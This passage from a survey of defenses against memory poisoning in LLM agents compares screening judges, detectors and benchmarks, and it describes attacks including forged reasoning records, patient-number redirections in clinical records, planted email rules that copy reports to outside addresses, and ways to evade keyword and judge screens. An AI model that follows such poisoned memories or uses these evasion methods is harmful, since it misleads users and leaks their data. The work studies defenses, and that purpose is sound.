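*MAFIA* (2026) ran the official A-MemGuard code with GPT-5.4-mini on MIMIC-III patient records, retrieving four records per question. Depending on the pair of patients, the judge flagged between 72% and 81% of the poisoned records that were retrieved. It also flagged between 41% and 48% of the legitimate ones, so an agent that retrieved four legitimate records would lose almost two on average. In a much smaller test in *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 poisoned entries and blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones. In *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that covers several ways of corrupting memory, A-MemGuard barely reduced average attack success against a Claude Sonnet 5 agent, from 35.2% to 33.4%.

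*SMSR* (2026) reports a better attack success rate, 3.8% in 450 trials, for a defense in the style of A-MemGuard. The defense answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. The test questions were about the policies of a company called Nexora, which the model could not know about, so the check always flagged the poisoned answers. It would presumably flag correct answers drawn from honest memory just as often, which would defeat the purpose of having a memory.

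FARMA, the attack in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, is the most direct test of the majority assumption. It forges records of the agent's own past reasoning, such as a note that it has already validated some data, and keeps the forgeries from standing out as a minority. The attacker needs repeated write access to the memory. On a clinical agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, and A-MemGuard did not reduce its success, whether the judge was a simple heuristic or a language model. The heuristic version lowered success only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. Those two agents also had other evidence to use in their decisions, which may be why the attack was weaker there.

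The paper's own defense, SENTINEL, uses five layers of rules to screen records as they enter the store. It omits a language-model judge to keep each check under a millisecond. SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% on the clinical and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 legitimate reasoning records, though with a sample that size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%.

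The clinical result depended on only one of the five layers, which looks for structural signs of forgery. Without it, the attack again succeeded every time. The layer's list of suspicious phrases came from FARMA's own templates, so the 0% was measured on the same attack used to build the defense. When an attacker who knew the rules paraphrased the forged records, the layer gave no significant protection. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* suggests using a language model to check the meaning of each claim, but does not test this.

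### MIND: a small detector in place of repeated audits

A-MemGuard calls a language model for every retrieved record at every step of a task. *MIND* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a small trained detector. A frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B reads the text but does not write a verdict. The detector uses the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while reading, for both the user's original question and the session after a record is added. The idea is that a poisoned record pulls the agent away from what the user first asked.

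The two vectors together have 8,192 numbers, much of which has nothing to do with the attack. An encoder compresses them to 64 numbers, following a principle called the information bottleneck. If *X* is the input, *Z* the compressed version and *Y* the label "benign" or "poisoned", training seeks to minimize

*I*(*Z*; *X*) − α · *I*(*Z*; *Y*),

where *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another and α sets the balance. The encoder thus discards most of the input but keeps what helps to predict the label. A classifier then draws several flat boundaries through the compressed space and accepts a record only if it lies on the benign side of all of them.

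Liu and colleagues trained the detector on sessions poisoned with AgentPoison. They tested it on StrategyQA against AgentPoison with new triggers, and on exam questions against MINJA. The averages below are over four agent models: DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The sequential monitor is a language-model judge that reads the growing sequence of user requests but not the memories.

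| Screen | Poison retrieved, StrategyQA | Wrong final answers, StrategyQA | Seconds per task, StrategyQA | Injection success, exam questions | Wrong final answers, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 55.9% | 23.1 | 49.7% | 30.9% |
| LLM Auditor | 33.1% | 42.1% | 29.1 | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 46.1% | 31.6% | 22.2 | 46.5% | 29.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 36.1% | 31.8% | 22.3 | 50.7% | 28.6% |
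| A-MemGuard | 30.5% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 15.2% | 23.2% |
| Sequential monitor | 45.6% | 33.5% | 32.2 | 0.5% | 22.1% |
| MIND | 19.6% | 31.3% | 23.1 | 4.3% | 20.4% |

MIND kept out the most poison on StrategyQA and added almost no time, while A-MemGuard more than tripled the time per task. But the StrategyQA agent was wrong about as often with MIND as with the perplexity filter or the DistilBERT classifier, which both let through far more poison. Liu and colleagues count any wrong answer as an attack success here, so mistakes unrelated to the attack may hide part of the difference.

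A-MemGuard cut retrieval of poisoned records by about a third in the later test, compared with 43% to 100% on StrategyQA in its own paper. The later test used a different retriever and five records per step, so the results show that the original figures depend on the setup, but not which figures an operator should expect.

The best results for language-model judges in any of these papers come from the exam questions. The Auditor reduced MINJA's injection success to 1.2% and the sequential monitor reduced it to 0.5%, both lower than MIND's rate. Dong and colleagues' judge, which gave one verdict per exam attack, flagged only 32%. A monitor that accumulates requests can also detect the progressive shortening, which no single question reveals. Liu and colleagues do not report how many legitimate requests the monitor blocked.

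One test suggests that screening can make an agent less accurate. On Qwen3-8B, MINJA had an injection success rate of only 3.1% without a defense, and every screen tested raised the agent's rate of wrong answers by one to four percentage points. In another case, MIND removed the poison from the passages retrieved for a question about whether the US Capitol is near the White House, leaving the agent with passages about hair and fried onions. The agent answered correctly from general knowledge, but general knowledge would not have helped it with a patient's prescriptions.

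The detector needs labeled examples of attacks, and Liu and colleagues used a different decision threshold for each of the two tasks. An operator facing an unknown attack would have no matching training examples and no obvious threshold.

### MemShield: a judge for some of the records

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, reduce the number of judge calls by looking first at who wrote the retrieved records and when. They consider only coordinated attacks, in which at least two of the four retrieved records are poisoned and share writers, times and a context tag, such as a session label. Three features measure the coordination:

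- the share of record pairs written close together in time;
- one minus the number of distinct writers divided by the number of records;
- the largest share of records with the same context tag.

In the paper's example, one account wrote three of the four records within seconds and in one session. Three of the six record pairs are close in time (0.5), there are two writers for four records (0.5), and three of the four records share a tag (0.75). The weighted combination is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the whole batch without calling a language-model judge. If the combined score is below the threshold, the judge rates how likely each record is to be malicious, and the highest rating decides.

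Split-conformal calibration sets the judge's threshold. It uses ratings on *N* clean batches to limit the chance of flagging another clean batch to α + 1/(*N* + 1). With α = 0.05 and *N* = 30, the limit is about 8.2%.

| Agent and judge model | Recall, judge alone | Recall, metadata check alone | Recall, both | False positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 12.2% |
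| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.4% |

The judge did not measurably improve recall. On Mistral-7B, it rated even clean records as almost certainly malicious, so calibration pushed the threshold to the maximum and the judge could not flag anything. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the 8B version. All four are open models well behind the strongest current ones, and the prompt was a single short question with a one-word answer, so the results are weak evidence of what a capable judge could do.

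In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das describe the combined system as staying within the 8.2% limit, but the average false positive rate in the slides is 9.6%. The limit applies only to the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean batches, and its false alarms add to the judge's.

The reported 67.8% reduction in judge calls also depends on the share of poisoned batches in the test. A batch skips the judge only if the metadata check flags it, so an ordinary clean batch still needs one call per record. Each test cell had 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones, and the whole reduction came from skipping the judge on nearly all the poisoned ones. In a deployment where almost every batch is clean, the reduction would shrink to roughly 5%.

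Recall fell to 0.73 when the attacker varied the writers, to 0.87 when the attacker spread out the writing times, and to 0.47 when the attack evaded all three features. The defense is not designed to detect a single poisoned record, although one is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed.

### A saving policy with a judge at retrieval

Of these proposals, only *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) places one language-model judge before the memory store and another after it. The paper's attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant through an ordinary email or calendar invitation. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistant saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and that content influenced a later task about 60% of the time.

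The defense, AM-Sentry, offers three saving policies. S1 asks a judge only whether a record will be useful later. S2 has the judge score four properties between 0 and 1: how identifiable the origin is (*o*), how reliable the information is (*r*), how far the record resembles an instruction (*t*) and how useful it is (*u*). Fixed formulas then decide:

usefulness *U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*, and vulnerability *V* = *t*(1 − *o*).

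S2 saves the record if *U* > 0.4 and *V* < 0.6. The vulnerability rule covers little. An instruction scores *t* = 1 and an untrusted email *o* = 0.2, so *V* = 0.8 and the policy rejects the record. The same instruction from a client's address has *o* = 0.5 and passes this rule. Contact details have *t* = 0.1, so *V* cannot exceed 0.1, and a plain fact scores zero whatever its source. A false change of a colleague's email address, one of the paper's attack examples, therefore only has to pass the usefulness rule.

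S3 is stricter. A judge fills in a seven-point checklist, including potential harm, data sensitivity, source trustworthiness and conflicts with other memories. A low score on harm means immediate rejection, and a weighted total decides the rest. A second judge then checks the scores and the record's source information for signs that the record manipulated the first judge.

The paper mainly reports results for the harder version of the attack, which uses false facts or polite requests instead of commands. The percentages are the share of poisoned records that each policy let into memory.

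| Policy | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | About 97% | About 80% | Almost all | Fewer, but it also blocks legitimate records |
| S2 | 71% at best | Little changed from S1 | 70–84% | More than under S1 |
| S3 | 15% on average over these three models | (same average) | (same average) | 77% |

The gain from S2 to S3 is large, and it needs a capable model. Llama-3.1-8B apparently could not handle the longer checklist.

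The second judge runs at retrieval and reads each returned record with the current question. It drops records that are irrelevant, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With S3 and the retrieval judge together, end-to-end attack success averaged below 12% on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. On Llama, the retrieval judge clearly made up for much of what the saving policy missed. Its contribution on the other models is hard to see, because if only 60% of saved attacks take effect, a 15% admission rate would give an end-to-end rate of about 9% even without it.

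The policies seem to affect ordinary work only slightly. On a simulated work week of 32 emails and calendar events, answer quality with the A-Mem memory system fell by at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for most models. Quality fell more with ExpeL, which stores past action plans, as the policy became stricter. The paper does not report the share of legitimate records that each policy rejected.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* also tested ChatGPT as a plain judge, prompting it to look for prompt injection in the planted emails. It caught 85% of those worded as commands but only 6% of the politely worded ones. DataFilter, a Llama model trained to detect such attacks, caught neither kind. S3 does better on the polite emails because it checks source and potential harm as well as wording. The attackers in these tests did not know about the checklist, and the paper leaves attackers who know about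 it to future work.

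## A trust-score sanitizer on a clinical-records agent

AM-Sentry's saving policies use a model's ratings of a record to decide whether to store it. Half a year earlier, in January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues had tested a broader score on the clinical agent that MINJA attacks. Their score, described in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, combines a model's judgment with keyword rules, code checks and a comparison with the correct answer. The sanitizer stored nothing in its one run with GPT-4o-mini. In its one run with Gemini-2.0-Flash, a Google model, most of the records it stored were poisoned.

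### How the score is built

The design has two layers. A guard, made up of fixed rules and a language model, checks the user's query and the agent's output. A memory layer then decides which records enter the store and which ones the agent gets back.

| Stage | What the system checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming query | Rules search for suspicious words, such as "refer" or the label "Knowledge:". If needed, a model classifies the query. | The system skips a high-risk query entirely. |
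| Agent's output | Rules search the code for dangerous operations, and a model may judge whether the code is relevant to the question. | Each failed check subtracts a fixed penalty from the trust score. |
| Candidate record | A program compares the answer with the dataset's correct answer, searches for known poisoning phrases and can rerun the code in an isolated environment. | The results adjust the score, which runs from 0 to 1. |
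| Storing | The score must be high enough, with no critical failure. | The system stores or rejects the record. |
| Retrieval | The score shrinks as the record ages, and rules search for poisoning phrases again. | The system drops records below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust. |

The paper does not give the penalty sizes, the storage threshold or the decay rate, so readers cannot recompute the scores.

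In MINJA's last round, the record about patients A and B has a clean question about A, and only the reasoning and the code switch to B, so the query rules find nothing. The code reads one patient's prescriptions, which is a safe operation, and it runs without error in an isolated environment. A model that judges relevance would have to detect that the patient number differs, since the record is otherwise a prescription lookup for a prescription question. The phrase rules work only if the redirection uses one of the listed wordings. Comparison with the correct answer is the most reliable check, because B's prescriptions are rarely the same as A's and the record would nearly always fail, but it needs the answer in advance.

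### Two runs, two opposite failures

The test set had 101 attack queries, each of which hid a redirection from one patient number to another in an otherwise legitimate clinical question. In each run, the same model served as both the agent and the guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Scores of rejected records | 0 to 0.40, mean 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.40, mean 0.35 |
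| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of stored records | none | 1.0 for every record |
| Poisoned records among those stored | 0 | 54 |

No poison entered memory in the GPT-4o-mini run, but a program that refused every write would have achieved the same result. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues acknowledge that the sanitizer also rejected benign records. If the memory is empty, the agent loses the benefit of long-term memory, which Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured in *EHRAgent*, the paper that introduced the agent. Running on GPT-4, it answered 59.0% of MIMIC-III questions correctly with long-term memory and 51.7% without it.

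The paper gives a blocking rate of 1.98% for the same run because the memory layer rejected records from two of the 101 attack queries. The other 99 never produced a record for it to judge, so the low rate does not mean that those attacks succeeded. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues think the guard probably intercepted many of the 99, but they give no count. Some may also have failed because the agent never reached a usable answer. The two layers together blocked every attack if the guard stopped all 99, but the defense had little to do with the outcome if the agent failed on most of them.

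In the Gemini run, two thirds of the 82 stored records were poisoned, and the agent was set to use four examples per question. Four records drawn at random would include at least one poisoned record about 99% of the time. Real retrieval favors records of similar questions, so this figure only illustrates how little clean memory was left.

The count of 54 poisoned records may also be too low. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues describe these records as containing instructions under the label "Knowledge:", and they class the other 28 as benign questions about the victims. But an agent with poisoned examples in its prompt can answer a benign question with the wrong patient's data, which creates a poisoned record without that label.

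### Whether the counts give a detection rate

The paper reports that the defense blocked 45.7% of the workload in the Gemini run (69 of 151 candidates, poisoned and legitimate together). It doesn't report how many of the 69 were poisoned, so the detection rate could fall anywhere in a wide range.

| Poisoned records among the 69 rejected | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 69 | 69 of 123 (56%) | 0 of 28 (0%) |
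| 47 | 47 of 101 (47%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| None | 0 of 54 (0%) | 69 of 97 (71%) |

The middle row is probably closest to what happened. If each of the 101 attack queries produced at most one record, no more than 47 of the rejected records were poisoned, because 54 poisoned records were stored. The total also fits, since 101 attack records and 50 records from questions about victims would make exactly 151 candidates. On that reading, the sanitizer rejected poisoned and legitimate records at almost the same rate, which is hardly better than chance. If 45 or fewer of the rejected records were poisoned, it did worse than chance. However, some of the 22 rejected records counted as legitimate may have contained answers about the wrong patient and deserved rejection.

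The GPT-4o-mini run provides even less evidence. The sanitizer rejected both records that came from attack queries, but a sanitizer that catches only half of all poisoned records would reject both a quarter of the time.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues looked for false positives and false negatives in the Gemini run and found none. They used these terms for records that the system stored despite a low score or rejected despite a high one, so finding none confirms only that the program applied its threshold correctly.

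The paper's abstract recommends calibrating that threshold carefully, but calibration would not have helped Gemini. No candidate scored between 0.40 and 1.0, so every threshold in that gap admits the same 82 records, and a lower one admits those 82 and some of the other candidates.

### Why the retrieval filter removed nothing

The second filter, applied at retrieval, was meant to catch what the first one missed. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had predicted that poisoned records would lose trust with age, so the memory would gradually recover. When they simulated retrieval on the 82 stored records with a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed none of them, because every record had entered with the maximum score and the filter reused that score.

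More time would not have solved the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that trust halves every *h* days, so that a record stored with score *t* has

effective trust = *t* · 2^(−age/*h*).

A record with *t* = 1 falls below 0.5 once it is older than *h* days, so the filter would discard poisoned and honest records at the same age. It would also favor recent poisoned records over older honest ones, and an attacker could repeat the injection whenever the old one expired. When all scores are equal and the records are about the same age, trust doesn't affect the ranking either. The agent then sees the records that rank highest on similarity, and MINJA's questions are designed to be similar.

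AM-Sentry's retrieval judge, by contrast, assesses each record from scratch. Trust weighting has also failed elsewhere. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) found that accuracy under attack was 31.7% with a released memory product's trust-weighted retrieval, compared with 30.0% with no defense.

The simulation applied only the trust threshold. The design's other retrieval check, a search for poisoning phrases, might have removed some of the 54 records. But a search for the same kind of phrase had already run, or should have run, when they were stored.

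### Correct answers and familiar phrases

The test made the sanitizer's task easier than it would be in use, partly because the trust score includes a comparison with the dataset's correct answers, once in the guard's assessment and again in the memory layer. A hospital that already had the correct answer to each question would not need the agent. A hospital does have feedback from users, but in MINJA that feedback comes from the attacker.

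Rerunning the agent's code is a poor check on its answer, because it shows only that the code runs. In tests by Shi and colleagues, EHRAgent produced runnable code for 85.9% of MIMIC-III questions but answered only 59.0% correctly. About a quarter of all questions therefore produced code that ran but gave a wrong answer, with no attacker involved. A strict comparison with correct answers would have rejected about 41% of these attack-free runs. Excluding wrong answers from a store of worked examples is sensible, but rejecting them does not mean detecting poisoned records.

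The other advantage was the wording of the attacks. The memory layer searches for phrases that refer one patient number to another, forbid use of the first or prescribe the second. The paper's example attack query contains all three, almost word for word. An attacker who had not read the rules could easily choose other words. The paper's appendix lists fifty redirections, written for a separate set of attack experiments, and only one has the listed "refer" form. The others are worded as mapping, merging, archiving or replacing the number.

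With these advantages, the perfect scores are hard to explain. "Knowledge:" was on the guard's keyword list, yet 54 stored records contained it. A redirected answer should also have failed the comparison with the correct one. Perhaps the agent ignored the redirection and answered correctly about the right patient, in which case the stored record would pair a malicious question with harmless code. Or the comparison may not have worked for attack queries. The records could do very different amounts of harm in these two cases. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues do not report how the agent answered later questions about the victims, so the attack success rate under the defense is unknown.

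### Model, rules or agent

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues blame the model's overconfidence. They think Gemini rated attacks as trustworthy when they came with a plausible justification, so the sanitizer filtered for confidence instead of safety. They may be right, but a score of 1.0 also means that none of the rules lowered it, and overconfidence does not explain why a keyword search failed.

The two runs don't isolate the guard model's effect either, because the agent's model changed along with the guard's. GPT-4o-mini may have been a stricter guard, or it may have been a weaker agent whose records failed the answer check for ordinary reasons. Passing Gemini's 151 candidates to a GPT-4o-mini guard would separate these explanations. The existing logs might also separate them, since they record the result of each check and the reasons for each rejection, but the paper reports only the final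 scores and decisions.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues planned to test the guard with only the input checks, with only the output checks, at different thresholds and with several random seeds, but they report just one run per model. Neither run included a stream of ordinary clinical questions, so the results don't show how much useful memory the sanitizer would discard in normal use. The paper leaves mixed traffic to future work. In separate experiments, legitimate records already in memory weakened the attack considerably, but those experiments did not use the sanitizer.

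Other work makes the overconfidence explanation more plausible but does not settle it. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built a memory that estimates a claim's reliability from its phrasing. False claims in an authoritative tone received an average reliability of 0.96, and hedged wording received 0.25. Singh wrote both the false claims and the extractor that rated them, and notes that this does not show that the trust-score sanitizer fails against a real adversary.

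Singh proposes capping a claim's trust at the level of its source, so that the claim's wording can lower its trust but never raise it. In a simulation with this cap, 50 false claims from a low-trust channel failed to displace a belief backed by four trusted claims. The cap would do little to protect the clinical agent, because the MINJA attack comes through the same channel as other users' questions.

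Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues propose checking each redirection of a patient number against a fixed reference database before the agent stores it, but they have not built or tested this check. It needs a list of patients whose files the hospital has merged, which is far easier to obtain than the correct answer to every question. The check would reject any redirection missing from the list, however confidently the attacker worded it.

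## Benchmarks that compare judges and rewriters on the same attacks

Most of the defense papers tested their own screen on one or two attacks. A benchmark runs every screen against the same, larger set of attacks, so the screens can be compared.

*A-MemGuard* cites a finding that detectors missed 66% of poisoned records. The figure comes from one such benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Dong and colleagues' general prompt did about as badly on exam and shopping questions but much better on clinical ones, so the miss rate depends heavily on the attack. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, points out that Agent Security Bench does not score the write to memory, the stored content and the later action as separate outcomes. A missed record therefore counts the same whether or not it would have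 led to harm. Leong's experiments and three other benchmarks from 2026 give a more detailed picture.

### The attacks, and what each judge reads

MPBench is the benchmark of Dash and colleagues. A language model wrote its 3,240 attacks from templates, in six classes. Three classes have a strong signal, meaning wording that a filter could pick out of the raw text:

- explicit commands to remember something;
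- conditional commands that take effect when the user gives an ordinary answer such as "yes";
- claims repeated throughout a document so that automatic summarization keeps them.

The weak-signal classes, which contain no such wording, are fabricated facts, invented records of successful past tasks, and extra steps planted in a task that the agent will turn into a reusable procedure.

The language-model judge in MPBench is PromptArmor, which runs on Llama-3.1-70B, an open Meta model from 2024. PromptArmor screens incoming text but not the record the agent later saves. Dash and colleagues compared it with three detectors built on smaller models.

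Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, put the judge at the write step instead. Their 1,227 cases each contain clean background notes, one or more harmful turns that may enter memory, and a later task with a correct answer and an answer the attacker wants. The cases fall into three levels:

- In a direct attack (353 cases), a single record states the harmful content, for instance that a company's server has moved to an address the attacker controls.
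- In a split attack (253 cases), several records look harmless alone and do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. One might mention a new server, another its speed and another its address.
- In a dormant attack (621 cases), a record contains a rule that matters only in a certain situation, such as sending a copy of every month-end report to an outside address.

The *MemPoison* judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. For each candidate record, it receives the text, a label for the source (the user, a tool or another agent) and a shortened summary of what the memory already holds. It returns a risk score, and the system blocks the record if the score is above 0.20. The judge does not see the later question. It scores each part of a split attack separately as it arrives, though the summary may include information from earlier parts. In one of the three memory designs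 that Gao and colleagues tested, the system first breaks each turn into single sentences, so the judge may score a sentence without seeing the sentences around it.

*MemForm* covers the process that turns experience into memory. Its agent does not keep individual records for later use. It condenses past experiences into a reusable policy of at most 120 words and then works from that policy. The benchmark interferes with this process in five ways:

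- Content poisoning writes a wrong policy straight into memory.
- Evidence poisoning replaces some of the true experiences with fabricated ones.
- Scope poisoning uses true experiences that lead the agent to apply a sound rule too widely.
- Selection poisoning changes which experiences the agent keeps from a fixed pool.
- Path poisoning changes only the order in which the agent processes them.

Scope, selection and path poisoning involve no false records. *MemForm*'s judge rates up to four records per call, which affects what it can notice. An evidence history has four records on average, three of them fabricated in the poisoned version, so one call can cover the whole history, but most of the records in it are fabricated. Scope and path histories have six records on average, so one call usually covers only part of a history.

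Leong tested a single attack that runs over four sessions. The agent can search a set of documents that includes a forged compliance memo telling it to copy outgoing email to an outside audit address, and a second document that repeats the address. The agent saves the rule in the first session. Two unrelated sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a status email. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads each retrieved document separately before the agent does. If the judge times out or gives a reply that the program cannot parse, the document goes through to the agent. Leong also tried a 7-billion-parameter judge and three frontier-model judges.

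### Results by attack class

The table lists the benchmarks separately because their figures measure different things. "Attacker's answer" is the share of later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In *MemForm*, this share covers only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and with clean memory. The *MemPoison* figures are averages over ten agent models, and the *MemForm* figures come from an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

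| Benchmark | What the figures count | Attack class | No screen | Judge that rejects | Screen that rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPBench | Attacks detected | Strong signal | – | 84.4% | – |
| MPBench | Attacks detected | Weak signal | – | 42.5% | – |
| MPBench | Legitimate inputs flagged | No attack | – | 1.0% | – |
| *MemPoison* | Attacker's answer | Direct | 45.4% | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| *MemPoison* | Attacker's answer | Split | 51.7% | 22.4% | 30.5% |
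| *MemPoison* | Attacker's answer | Dormant | 76.7% | 19.2% | 36.1% |
| *MemPoison* | Correct answers | No attack | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| *MemForm* | Attacker's answer | Content | 31.7% | 30.7% | 31.7% |
| *MemForm* | Attacker's answer | Evidence | 66.2% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| *MemForm* | Attacker's answer | Scope | 70.4% | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| *MemForm* | Attacker's answer | Selection | 68.9% | 68.2% | 68.9% |
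| *MemForm* | Attacker's answer | Path | 56.8% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| *MemForm* | Wrong answers with clean memory | No attack | 0% by definition | 0% | 0% |
| Leong | Email sent to the attacker | Forged compliance rule | – | No meaningful reduction (1.5B judge) | – |

The rewriting screen shown for *MemPoison* is erase-and-check, which deletes suspicious passages from a record and then checks what is left.

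### MPBench: detection follows the wording

PromptArmor caught twice the share of strong-signal attacks as of weak-signal ones. The percentages fit a test on 300 attacks (180 strong and 120 weak) and 300 legitimate inputs. If so, PromptArmor caught 152 of the strong attacks and 51 of the weak ones, and wrongly flagged three legitimate inputs. The 180/120 split would also match 60 attacks from each of five classes, with none from the class of planted procedure steps. Dash and colleagues report detection only by signal strength, so it isn't clear whether fabricated facts or invented task records were harder to catch.

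The false positive rate is the best result here for a judge, partly because the legitimate set includes texts with information the agent ought to save. With three errors in 300, the true rate could still be close to 3%. The legitimate texts were also generated, and real mail may be more unusual.

How many of the missed attacks reach memory depends on the agent. Dash and colleagues ran the attacks without a screen on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw, which saves far less readily, stored the fabricated facts in 8.3% of cases, and HERMES stored them in 64.5%. For invented task records, the shares were 31.7% and 73.3%. If PromptArmor had screened the inputs and missed stored and unstored attacks equally often, about 5% of the fabricated facts would still have entered OpenClaw's memory and about 37% would have entered HERMES's. A stricter saving policy would therefore have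 prevented more of these attacks than the 70-billion-parameter judge.

Dash and colleagues then adapted the detectors to memory poisoning. PromptArmor detected 74.5% of strong-signal attacks, down from 84.4%, and about the same share of weak-signal attacks as before. It flagged 2.7% of legitimate inputs. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and does not come from the model or its training.

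The result for PIGuard, an 86-million-parameter classifier, makes that conclusion less certain. Retraining raised its detection of weak-signal attacks from 18.3% to 46.7%, a little above PromptArmor's rate, and its false positive rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. The text of weak-signal attacks must therefore contain something a classifier can learn. It may only be the style of Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote all of them, in which case the gain would disappear against a human attacker. PromptArmor also runs on Llama-3.1-70B, and Dash and colleagues did not test a judge from another model family.

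The remaining two detectors, CommandSans and DataFilter, would be hard to use without modification because they flagged 45% and 53% of legitimate inputs, respectively. DataFilter still caught only 23% of the attacks.

### MemPoison: a judge that works, at an unknown price

Gao and colleagues argue that write-time screening can stop a record that is harmful on its face but has to admit records that become harmful later, through combination with other records or a trigger. Their own figures for the language-model judge support this only for split attacks.

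The judge cut the share of answers that were the attacker's by 73% for direct attacks, 57% for split attacks and 75% for dormant ones. Dormant attacks still succeeded more often than direct ones after screening, mainly because they had succeeded much more often before it. The month-end report example shows why a judge can often catch dormant attacks. The rule has no effect until the end of the month, but anyone who reads it can see that it sends financial reports to an outside address.

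Split attacks are harder for a different reason: some of their parts are true. A judge does have several chances to stop one, since removing a single part can be enough. Apart from a combination of several defenses, the screen that worked best on split attacks multiplied each record's relevance score by a fixed weight for its source, from 1.0 for the original background notes down to 0.3 for messages from other agents. It didn't judge content. The weighting lowered the success rate of split attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, probably because the agent retrieved only three records per question, and the attack fails if one of its parts isn't among them. On direct and dormant attacks, where one record is enough, it lowered the success rate by less than five percentage points.

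The judge may have recognized the attacks, or it may have discarded most unfamiliar records, which would also produce nearly equal cuts for direct and dormant attacks. Gao and colleagues include a control that rejects every update. It lowered the attack's success rate to 3.7%, but the agent answered correctly only 2.2% of the time when it needed a legitimate update. They report the false positive rate on legitimate updates only for this control, so it is unclear how far the judge relied on recognizing attacks rather than rejecting updates indiscriminately.

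Two figures give partial evidence of how many clean records the judge lost. For defenses with an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues chose the setting that kept about 85% of clean records in a separate calibration set. If the judge lost 15% of clean records in use, independently of each other, an agent that needed three particular records would be missing at least one 39% of the time. That is far higher than PromptArmor's 1%. But the agent's accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The two figures are compatible if the judge mostly lost records that the test questions did not need, or if it rejected fewer records in the test than during calibration.

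Accuracy without an attack is an even weaker measure for the rule-based screens in the same test. One of them, the consistency check, compares a new record with trusted memories and computes

risk = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*),

where *a* is the word overlap with a trusted memory, *s* indicates a mismatch in details such as web or email addresses, and *u* indicates words such as "update" or "replace". It rejects a record when the risk exceeds 0.58. This check beat the judge on direct attacks, where it left the attacker 4.8% of answers. But suppose a company really does move its server and somebody writes "update" and the new address. Then *s* and *u* contribute 0.55 on their own, and a word overlap of 7% is enough for rejection. The system admitted the clean background notes without checking them, so the reported accuracy of 93.7% cannot reflect mistakes of this kind. The same applies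 to the combination of rules and source weighting that had the lowest overall attack success of any defense in the main comparison, 10.7% compared with 17.8% for the judge.

Other choices in the benchmark make the judge's task harder. Human reviewers examined 2,575 candidate cases and threw out 1,007, mostly direct attacks, often because the planted content was too explicit or too easy to detect. They kept a case only if the injected content looked harmless. The judge's 12.1% on direct attacks therefore comes from cases already selected for plausibility. On the other hand, the judge is prompted to look for hidden changes to routing, credentials and addresses, the kinds of changes that appear in the benchmark's examples.

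A program labeled the agent's answers by matching words. Gao and colleagues checked it against two human annotators on 800 answers. The program labeled as poisoned all 193 answers that both annotators considered poisoned, but also 63 that both considered ambiguous. The success rates in the table are therefore probably somewhat too high, both with and without a screen.

Retrieval changed the results as much as screening did. The main experiments used a small memory and picked records by word overlap. In a further test without any defense, Gao and colleagues put the attacks into the existing memory system Mem0, together with 500 unrelated records. Attacks succeeded about 21% of the time when Mem0 searched by meaning alone and at least 38% when it also used keyword search. Searching by meaning alone also gave more correct answers without an attack. The 21% rate is close to the 17.8% measured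 with the judge in the main experiments, although the two figures come from different memories and agent models.

The perplexity filter had stopped InjecMEM's gibberish completely, but here it still let the attacker control 58.6% of answers, and it lowered the agent's accuracy without an attack to 61.3%. The poisoned records were fluent prose, while some legitimate ones were technical notes full of addresses and configuration values.

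### MemForm: nothing in the record looks wrong

On *MemForm*, the judge changed almost nothing. Its largest effect was on path poisoning, where the attacker's share fell by 3.2 percentage points, a difference of at most seven answers on the benchmark's 209 path questions. For content poisoning, the class closest to *MemPoison*'s direct attacks, the share fell from 31.7% to 30.7%.

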